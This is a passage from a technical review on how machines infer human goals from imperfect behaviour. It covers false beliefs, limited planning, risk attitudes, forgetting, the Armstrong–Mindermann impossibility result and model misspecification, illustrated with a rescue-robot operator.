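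The researchers simulated all 870 possible switches among 30 recipes. The simulated cooks kept to one goal, switched once, or switched once with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. The researchers mainly compared their method with a Bayesian filter by Jain and Argall, which allows for a chance of switching but relies on recent actions. When the goal stayed the same, both methods identified the right recipe around the middle of the task. When it changed, the researchers' method identified the new recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps, including when the cooks made mistakes.

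In a demonstration on a real robot, one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait and put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The new method quickly detected the change, while the filter did not recognise it until the last step.

This approach depends on a complete list of recipes. If a cook is making an unlisted dish, the robot will treat the first action that fits no recipe as a change of goal. It will then discard earlier actions until it finds a listed recipe to help with. A slip can trigger the same search, but the robot may drop the slip from its selections once later actions conflict with it.

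### Incomplete instructions as evidence

In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested how well people and language models fill the gaps in incomplete instructions, using a game where a helper fetches keys so that a player can reach a gem. In one scenario, the player stops at a red door and asks for "a red key for this door", but a second red door also blocks the way to the gem. A helper who has worked out the player's goal brings two keys.

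Across 20 scenarios, 52 participants identified the player's goal 80% of the time. GPT-4o did so 85% of the time when given seven worked examples of the reasoning, but only 50% of the time when given roughly the same briefing as the participants. It typically erred by treating the request as a task in itself and ignoring the gem. Participants also had trouble when a request had several plausible readings. Only 56% identified the goal when the player asked for "the red key" and there were two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door.

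Much newer models still tend to take instructions too literally. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe a user who asks a software agent to retry payments that time out. The shop's records show that most of these payments have already gone through, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice. The user does not know about the earlier charges, and the agent can find out only by checking the records.

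Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks like this one, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The opening instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with these instructions than with complete ones. The models scored 16 to 34 points higher when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence than when they carried it out literally. In most of the remaining failures, the agents never opened the decisive record, overlooked evidence they had already produced, or fixed the reported case without finding the rule behind it.

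However, a machine cannot infer everything from its surroundings. In an analysis of 100 real coding sessions, 56% of opening instructions lacked something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, but the rest would have had to come from the user.

The effect of missing information also depends on its type. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the goal, the background information or the constraints from 48 computer tasks, or made them vague, and tested five current models in 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. An agent that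 breaks an unstated rule can deliver work that looks complete, so this failure is harder to notice than the unfinished tasks that unclear goals often produce. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the constraint violations.

Current models are much better at understanding a stated goal than at supporting their choices with evidence. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents on websites, Gemini and Claude scored 94% and 91% on understanding requests in English, but only 56% and 37% on backing up their choices with evidence from the site.

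Designers also cannot count on a model to ask about what it has not been told. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave several open-weight models a person's plan and only some of the goals behind it. In one example, the model was told that the person wanted one block on top of another, but not that they also wanted to hold a third block and stack two more. None of the models asked a question, but the prompt called for a complete list of goals in a single answer.

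Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that inference alone can never fully reveal what someone wants, because some priorities leave no trace a machine can observe. People also forget to mention objectives that they later recognise as important. They propose that AI systems keep a visible record of a person's goals, in which inferred goals remain provisional until the person endorses them. They have not tested the idea, and an operator would have little time to maintain such a record during a rescue. The helicopter crews' four buttons were a simpler way to serve the same purpose, since a pilot could see the software's guess at a glance and correct it with one press.

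## Modelling false beliefs, short planning, forgetting and attitudes to risk

Noisy rationality models treat every departure from the best action as random. A structured model of error attributes each departure to a cause, such as an outdated map or a memory lapse, and predicts how a person affected by that cause would act. The machine then has to infer both the cause and the goal, often from the same few actions.

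In the earlier junction example, with equal priors and β = 1, an operator heading for the casualty turns right with probability 0.12, and one heading for the valve does so with probability 0.88. After a right turn, a plain noisy-rationality model therefore assigns the casualty goal a probability of 0.12.

Now suppose the designer allows a 30% chance that the operator thinks rubble blocks the left corridor, one minute in. An operator with that belief expects to waste two minutes by going left, whichever goal he or she has, and so turns right with probability 0.88. The chance of a right turn under the casualty goal becomes an average over the two possible beliefs:

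0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.084 + 0.264 = 0.348

Under the valve goal, the chance of a right turn is 0.88 with either belief. The new probability of the casualty goal is

0.348 / (0.348 + 0.88) = 0.28

The valve is still the better guess, but the machine has less reason to act on it. If the operator wants to reach the casualty, there is a 76% chance (0.264 / 0.348) that the false belief caused the turn, and the most useful help would be to tell the operator that the corridor is clear.

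The difference grows when the error repeats. Under plain noisy rationality, five right turns in a row gave odds of about 22,000 to one in favour of the valve. But if one old map shows all five left corridors as blocked, the operator holds the false belief either at every junction or at none. A machine that allows for this belief has odds that level off at about 3.3 to one, however many times the operator turns right. The drawback is that right turns alone can never raise its probability for the valve above 77%, even when the operator wants the valve.

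In general, for a goal g, a belief b and an action a,

P(g, b | a) ∝ P(a | g, b) · P(b) · P(g)

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends this rule to a whole history of actions and changing beliefs. In the version it computes, the observer assumes that the person knows the surroundings perfectly and infers those surroundings from the person's behaviour. At the junction, that observer would treat the operator's right turn as evidence that rubble really does block the left corridor. With a 30% prior probability of real rubble, the probability of the casualty goal is again 0.28. If the machine is uncertain about the corridor, the turn alone therefore cannot show whether the operator is mistaken or has information the machine lacks.

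Many structured models follow an approach called *computational rationality*. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes it as an extension of Simon's bounded rationality, in which people make the best use they can of limited mental resources. On this view, an operator reasons soundly given what he or she knows, remembers and has time to work out, and those limits produce predictable errors. A machine can use such a model only if it is precise enough to give each action a probability. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) notes that one of the best-known accounts of the approach is largely informal.

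### False beliefs

An operator can be wrong about how the machine responds. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer what people believe the controls do. They record people on tasks whose goals are known, then search for the rules of motion that would make the recorded actions close to optimal. They still model people as noisily rational, but calculate the value of each action from the physics people imagine.

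The recordings must cover several tasks. If everyone steered towards the same target, the software could fit any behaviour with a model in which people think every button leads there. Different targets rule out this model, because the same beliefs about the buttons have to account for all the journeys.

Once the software has a model of what a person believes, it can help with a task without being told the goal. When the person presses a button, the software infers where they expected the button to take the craft, then carries out the action that will actually bring the craft closest to that point.

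Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person made 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without. Comparing 100 versions of the game's physics in software showed that people played as though the game were slower and its forces weaker than they really were. With assistance, they had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes.

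Players felt more in control with the assistance, even though it replaced some of their commands. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. The spacecraft also flew 30% slower on average with assistance, which may account for some of the improvement. Nobody could check the inferred beliefs directly, so the evidence for them is that assistance based on them helped.

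The software learned from earlier participants' unassisted play before assisting the next one, so it corrected a misconception that participants shared. It also assumed that the misconception would last. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that this method and several similar ones treat a person's behaviour as fixed over time. If an operator gradually masters the controls, the software could end up correcting errors he or she no longer makes.

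People can also act on incomplete information because they have overlooked something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who keeps only some of the objects on the road in mind. The driver chooses which objects to track by weighing how good a plan they would allow against the effort of tracking them. Habits bias this choice, so someone used to driving in southern California might tend to ignore ice.

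To infer these habits, the machine takes each set of objects the driver might have had in mind. It calculates how probable the observed driving would be given that set, and how probable the set would be for a driver with a given habit. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover those habits from 125 trips each. They estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried ten times the penalty and ended the trip, so drivers usually noticed parked cars even if they had a habit of ignoring them. The most dangerous blind spots may therefore be among the hardest to detect from ordinary behaviour.

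After finding a false belief, the machine must decide whether to mention it. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) compares its own record of where objects are with its estimate of where a person thinks they are. A language model then picks out the discrepancies that matter for the person's current activity, and the robot mentions only those. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until the belief stops the person from making progress, such as when a man cannot find an apple because it is now in the refrigerator. Waiting avoids needless interruptions at home, but in the damaged building it could delay the operator by minutes when the casualty needs help urgently.

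### Planning only a few steps ahead

Noisy rationality poorly describes an operator who has not planned far enough ahead to see a dead end, because it makes the chance of a mistake depend only on how bad the consequences are. In practice, the chance of a mistake also depends on how hard the right answer is to find.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates short planning with a maze containing two stars. The walker prefers the orange star and goes to it when the route is easy to find. When finding the route takes a longer search, the walker goes to the blue star, even though the orange one is no further away. A noisily rational walker would behave the same way in both cases, whereas one who searches only a limited number of moves ahead would switch. A helper who knew the walker's search was limited could point out the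 first turn.

Jacob and colleagues infer the depth of a person's search together with the person's goal. This is computationally practical because many search methods improve their answer as they run, so the machine can run the search once to the greatest depth and read off what the person would have done after stopping at any earlier point.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated walkers who looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. It predicted 44% of the walkers' moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality, and recovered the search depths almost perfectly, but these walkers followed the model's assumptions exactly. When they applied the method to human chess games, it predicted 44.2% of moves, barely more than the 43.8% for an existing method that also adapts to players' ratings. The estimated search depth was more informative, since it rose with the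 player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* separates mistakes in planning from mistakes in goals and actions. Its simulated agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. At any step, it may also make an unintended move or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. The paper compares the model's inferences about the agent's goal with those of people who watched animations of the agent.

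In one animation, the agent wanted a red gem behind two locked doors. It spent a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needed, which made the red gem permanently unreachable. People became confident that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they knew it could no longer get there. The model's inferences matched theirs, whereas inferences based on noisy rationality shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

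In another animation, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words and produced "paer". People and the model inferred that it was trying to spell "pear", while the noisy rationality model ranked "reap" higher because it would take fewer moves to reach. Across 16 animations in each experiment, the full model correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words.

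For simple slips in the gem experiment, noisy rationality matched people's judgements slightly better than the full model did. It also did well in the word experiment when a planning mistake took only a move or two to undo. The full model is therefore most useful for mistakes that last or that put the goal out of reach. Human observers in the word experiment also inferred the goal well without an exact diagnosis of the mistake, as they correctly described unintended moves only 20% of the time.

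The same person may plan further ahead in one situation than in another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by training several simulated planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different lengths of time into the future. Another program then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

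Kim and colleagues used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. On scenes held back from training, the method predicted 65% of the actions in the road-crossing task, compared with 55% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the driving game, the figures were 72% and 63%. They also cite earlier evidence that time pressure makes people plan less far ahead. A planning depth estimated during a calm exercise may therefore be too high for the same operator in an emergency.

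### Attitudes to risk

Some people prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. *Prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics, explains such choices by assuming that people distort both the outcomes and the odds. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give this model to robots. A reward R has the subjective value

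v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses

When a and b lie between 0 and 1, each further dollar or minute matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses matter more than gains of the same size. A second formula distorts the probability p of a loss:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

When δ is below 1, the person gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A similar formula applies to gains. The person then chooses by noisy rationality, using these distorted values instead of the real ones. The machine has to infer the distortion's parameters as well as the person's goal.

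Suppose the operator wants to reach the casualty, but there is a 5% chance that the weak ceiling in the left corridor will delay the robot by 20 minutes. The left corridor takes 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 minutes on average, against 6 for the right. With δ at 0.7, the operator treats the 5% chance as if it were 11%, so the left corridor seems to take 6.2 minutes even if the operator judges times correctly. At β = 1, this operator turns right 54% of the time, compared with 27% for one who weighs the odds accurately. A right turn by this operator is therefore much weaker evidence against the casualty goal.

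Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late, while running a red light would mean a $500 ticket. Most people chose to stop, even when the light turned red only 5% of the time and accelerating was the better bet. Noisy rationality and prospect theory predicted people's choices equally well when the light usually turned red, but prospect theory did significantly better when it rarely did.

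Ten people then stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot assumed noisy rationality, it predicted that they would gamble and often reached for the cup they wanted. When it used prospect theory, the human-robot pairs finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

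Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, but giving up one point on average to avoid a probable collapse is hardly a mistake that needs correcting. Their robot predicted the choice and kept out of the way, which is also a sensible response to a cautious operator unless the delay threatens the mission. The model's extra parameters can fit chance patterns when data are scarce, and the robot must know the real odds and rewards. Both studies involved single choices, although the researchers also report better predictions for sequences of choices in a simple grid.

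### Forgetting

A forgetful operator may lose a correct belief from one moment to the next, so the machine has to keep track of what the operator still remembers. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who works out what is probably true from their remaining memories, then acts sensibly on that belief. At every step, the person forgets each remembered sighting of an important object with probability θ.

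Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. A simulated user starts in a corridor, near a room that contains an object such as a ball. The corridor splits into two arms at the far end, and the user must choose the arm with the matching object. The user sees only the nearby squares and earns more for finishing quickly. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 11 rates of forgetting, so each user learned to cope with its own memory.

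With perfect memory, the user looked into the room once and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, the user stayed to look at the object several times. Repeated looks help because a single sighting has only a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three steps in memory, while the chance that at least one of three sightings survives is 52%. At θ = 0.7, the user forgot the object on the way and went back to check. With no memory, the user skipped the room and guessed. Under a model that assumes perfect memory, the extra looks and the trip back would seem pointless.

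The machine has to estimate both θ, which stays the same, and the contents of the user's memory, which keep changing. Zhu and colleagues use *nested particle filtering*, which puts one set of weighted guesses inside another. The outer set contains possible values of θ, and each of these has its own inner set of guesses about what the user remembers. After each action, the machine does the following:

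1. It updates every guessed memory with what the user has just seen, and applies forgetting at the rate θ that the guess belongs to.
2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe, and how likely such a user would be to take the action observed.
3. It multiplies the weight of the guess by that probability.
4. It raises or lowers the weight of each θ according to how well its whole inner set predicted the action.

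For example, if the user returns to the room shortly after seeing the ball, low values of θ lose weight, because a user with a good memory would rarely do that. The guesses keep the calculation manageable. An exact one would have to cover every possible sequence of memories, and the number of sequences grows rapidly with each step.

Zhu and colleagues ran the filter for 100 steps on users with every rate of forgetting. The average error in the estimate of θ was 90% lower by step 45 than after the first step, and 95% lower by step 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the estimate wavered for a while between 0.4 and 0.6, because both rates can lead to the same actions.

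They then built an assistant that could stay silent without penalty, remind the user of something seen earlier for a small penalty, or suggest the next move for a larger one. It learned by trial and error when to do each. It rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or lower. For moderately forgetful users, it gave more reminders and suggestions, often just before they had to choose an arm. When θ was 0.9 or higher, it relied more on direct suggestions, since these users would probably forget a reminder immediately.

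All the users in these experiments were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed. The assistant was also given the layout of the maze and the correct arm, so it had to infer only the user's memory, not the goal. The users believed every reminder and followed a suggested move only when they were unsure what to do. A real operator might have a good reason to reject a reminder, for instance if the corridor has changed since the robot last saw it.

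### Choosing the right kind of error

*Human irrationality* compares many kinds of error by treating each as a change to the same calculation. The *Bellman update* is a standard way of working out how good a situation is:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, and s′ is a state that action a might lead to. For each action, the formula adds the immediate reward r to the value of each possible next state, which is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. It then averages these totals, weighted by the probability P of each next state, and keeps the highest average across the actions. The update is repeated for every state until the values settle, so that they come to reflect distant rewards as well as immediate ones.

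| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy rationality |
| Probabilities P | Likely outcomes seem certain | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities P | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism |
| Reward r | Losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and later reward | The best single moment counts for most | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
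| Discount factor γ, or number of repetitions | Smaller γ, or only a few repetitions | Short-sightedness |

Reddy and colleagues' players also had the wrong probabilities P, because they misjudged where each thruster would take them. Forgetting does not fit the table, since the update assumes the person always knows the current state.

The researchers simulated people with each bias in small random decision problems and tested how well a machine could infer their reward functions. When the machine knew the person's bias exactly, it learned more from biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion.

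Errors, like the random slips at the junction, can give information about rewards that perfect behaviour would not. In one example, a walker on a frozen lake can reach a distant reward of 4 or a nearby one worth either 1 or nothing. A perfect planner heads for the distant reward in both cases, so its choice does not show what the nearby one is worth. A short-sighted walker heads for the nearby reward only if it is worth something.

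A driving simulation gave a similar result. The machine had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the machine learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Watching these drivers cut the machine's uncertainty by half, equivalent to narrowing four possibilities to two.

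If a walker takes the small nearby reward because the large one is too far ahead to consider, a machine that assumes the walker is rational apart from random errors infers that the walker values the two almost equally. In the random problems, assuming the wrong bias did far more damage than the differences between biases did. However, a machine that confused two forms of short-sightedness (planning only a limited number of steps ahead and heavily discounting later rewards) still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

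These experiments used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the results against it. Each simulated person had a single bias, whereas real people have a mixture, including some that psychologists have yet to describe. A designer therefore has to decide which biases to allow for. An operator's actions may not show which biases they have because, as Kim and colleagues note, different combinations of reward function and planning process can produce the same behaviour.

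## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

When an operator turns right at the junction, the goal may lie in the right wing, or the operator may want to reach the casualty and be mistaken about the route. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching the operator, for however long, is never enough by itself to find out. A machine could predict everything the operator would do in every situation and still not know what the operator wanted, unless it started with some assumption about how people turn goals into actions.

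### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner, which includes the person's biases and errors, turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The machine observes π and has to recover both p and R. They assume that it already knows π perfectly, so a shortage of data cannot be the problem.

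For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. An operator with this planner would turn right whether they wanted to reach the casualty, close the valve or wreck the robot, so seeing the operator turn right rules out none of these goals.

This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell faced, where many reward functions fit optimal behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity Ng and Russell faced. Combining observations does not help here, because the planner that ignores its reward function fits the operator's behaviour in every environment.

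The machine also has no policy that is safe whatever the operator's goal is. *Regret* is the value a machine loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which shows that, for any policy an uninformed machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest possible. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors without knowing which one the operator wants, and the right one is worth 1 point and the other −1. If it picks the wrong corridor, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 under either goal, and no other rule guarantees less.

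### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They compare the true explanation with several absurd ones. In the table, the true explanation is that the operator wants to reach the casualty and has an old map that shows the left corridor as blocked.

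| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and turns right anyway |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to turn right for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes turning right, and always does what he or she dislikes |
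| Plans with the old map (true) | Reaching the casualty is good | Wants the casualty and is mistaken about the route |
| Plans with the old map, but for the opposite of the reward (reversed) | Reaching the casualty is bad | Wants to avoid the casualty, and plans as if trying to reach it |

Each of these pairs predicts exactly the same actions, and the first three are also among the simplest pairs that do. Running the planner in any such pair on its reward function yields π, so one more instruction turns a program for the pair into a program for π. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π. A few lines of code also turn π into any of the first three pairs, so those three cannot be much more complex than π.

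The true pair of planner and goals needs more information than the absurd pairs, because it has to specify which parts of the operator's behaviour are errors and how large each error is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to reproduce details like these. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations over the true one.

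The reversed pair, (−p, −R), causes a separate problem because it produces the same behaviour as the true pair. If −p is the planner that does for any reward function what p would do for its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair is as detailed as the true one, and their programs differ in length by little more than two minus signs. A robot that inferred the reversed pair would try to keep the operator away from the casualty.

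### Steps that rest on judgement

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stood for the true pair, which would then be the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the operations that build the absurd pairs and the reversed pair add no more than a small constant c to the length. How small c must be is a matter of intuition. Still, a language with a short name for the true pair would be hard to design, because it would have to contain a theory of human error, which the machine lacks.

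Even if the true and reversed pairs are about equally simple, a small difference in length can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits would favour one pair by about 1,000 to one. This would reliably identify the true pair only if it were always the shorter one. But reversing the reversed pair gives back the true one, so either could be shorter, depending on details of the language used to describe them that have nothing to do with the operator.

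Other measures of simplicity do not fix the method. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores rewards is still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the first three pairs, but not mixtures of them that use one absurd explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

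The weakest step is the claim that the true pair is complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they admit that nobody can define those judgements formally. Their evidence is that the judgements vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. This variation suggests, but does not prove, that the true pair contains information that π does not. The argument from the reversed pair does not depend on this step, because if psychologists found a very short theory of human error, its reverse would be very short too.

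### Assumptions that can settle it

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person went wrong, even though the theorem applies to people as well as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. One such assumption, noisy rationality, fixes the planner in advance, which excludes every absurd pair in the table but also the old-map explanation.

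Knowing the reasoning behind an action can also help separate goals from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. If she calls because her cards suggest she will win, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confidence suggests he will win, she wants him to have it, perhaps to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could read her reasoning would know which she wanted. To read a human operator's reasoning, a machine would have to know what the operator's brain activity means, which requires further assumptions.

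Speech is a more practical source of evidence. An operator who says "I'm going to the casualty" gives the machine a strong reason to treat a right turn as a mistake. But speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that would produce those words whatever the goal also fits them, so the machine must assume that operators usually mean what they say. This assumption is reasonable when a trained crew gives a destination, but less safe when people describe their own values, because their answers can change with the order of the questions.

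A designer can also supply some information about the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a condition from economics that identifies the reward function exactly: the observer must know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, if the machine had the right model of how the operator chooses, and was told that leaving the robot parked was always worth nothing to the operator, it could calculate what every other action was worth. The designer would have to supply that zero value because it cannot be inferred from the operator's behaviour.

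### Learning the errors from data

A machine might also learn what kinds of mistakes an operator makes by observing tasks where the goal is already known, such as training exercises. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They then held the network fixed and searched for the reward function that best explained new behaviour.

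To avoid the impossibility result, one method has to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who consistently did the worst thing for the opposite goal would behave the same as someone who planned well for the real one. The method therefore also assumes either that the machine knows the goals in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to the person.

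The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators, with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, on random grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They scored each method by the share of the available reward a machine would earn by acting on the reward function it had inferred.

| How the network models the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
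| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86% |
| Learns the planner with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. For the demonstrator that planned perfectly, this version learned almost nothing about the goal, yet it predicted 72% of moves on new grids with rearranged walls, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. A machine's success at predicting an operator's next move is therefore poor evidence that it has correctly inferred what the operator wants.

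The 90% score depended on giving the machine the goals for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The network also planned inaccurately. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact calculation scored 98%, while the network trained on known goals scored 87%. The exact calculation also scored higher for every demonstrator that had a bias but no random noise, even though it did not account for bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

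Their results for noisy demonstrators are more encouraging. When a demonstrator was both overconfident and noisy, the exact calculation scored 9% and the learned planner 79%. Real operators are noisy as well as biased, so learning the planner may be more useful than the researchers' conclusion suggests, although an exact calculation that allowed for noise might have scored as well.

### The cost of a slightly wrong model

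Any assumption about the planner will be slightly wrong, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model of the person causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Under the two theorems of Hong and colleagues mentioned earlier, the answer is different for contrived cases than for more typical ones. The researchers describe the reward function by a list of numbers θ, and measure the model's error by its *divergence* from the person. The divergence is zero when the model gives every action its true probability, and it grows as the model gives lower probabilities to what the person does.

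The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as joystick positions. Take any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small. There is then a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and for every reward function, and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones observed, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ × the largest possible squared distance

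where θ\* is the true list of numbers, θ̃ is the inferred one and ‖ ‖ is the distance between them.

The proof uses an operator with an odd compulsion. Suppose the operator wants to go left and behaves as the model predicts, except for a strong attraction to one precise joystick position on the far right. This range is so narrow that the operator's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. But if the machine's only observation falls inside it, the machine will infer that the operator wants to go right.

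The optimistic theorem excludes such spikes by requiring *strong log-concavity*. If the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c. An action that becomes less likely as θ increases can then never become more likely again as θ increases further. Under this condition,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

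where the left side averages over the sets of actions that the person might produce, and the right side over the states the person visits.

The inferred θ is the one that makes the observed actions most probable, which can be pictured as the top of a hill. A slightly wrong model can move the top only a little if the hill is steep (a large c), but a long way if the hill is nearly flat. With an average divergence of 0.01, the limit on the squared error is 0.01 if c is 2, and 1 if c is 0.02. Because the theorem limits the squared error, halving the limit on the error itself requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

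The navigation problem that violates this condition is a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be very loose. A further result puts an upper bound on the divergence that a false belief about the effects of actions can cause. With the five actions, top reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98 used in the researchers' grid tests, that bound is 75,000 times the error in the belief.

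The tests by Hong and colleagues therefore matter more than the guarantee. On three simulated grids, the demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the game Reddy and colleagues used, simulated pilots had false beliefs about the thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the machine's model of the demonstrator diverged from the demonstrator's actual behaviour. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the machine's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake. The conditions were favourable because the machine had to infer only one number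 in each test.

### Options the person never considered

A machine can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its bright packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging and high prices. An operator who takes a long corridor because the camera does not show a side door could mislead a robot in the same way.

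Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids containing patches of lava. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list of the person's options.

| Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| More than the person had | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some extra, some missing | Yes | −0.001 |
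| More than the person had | No | 0.23 |
| Some extra, some missing | No | 2.06 |

The first two results mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the harm and benefit cancel out on average if a person would make the same choice from either list and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other.

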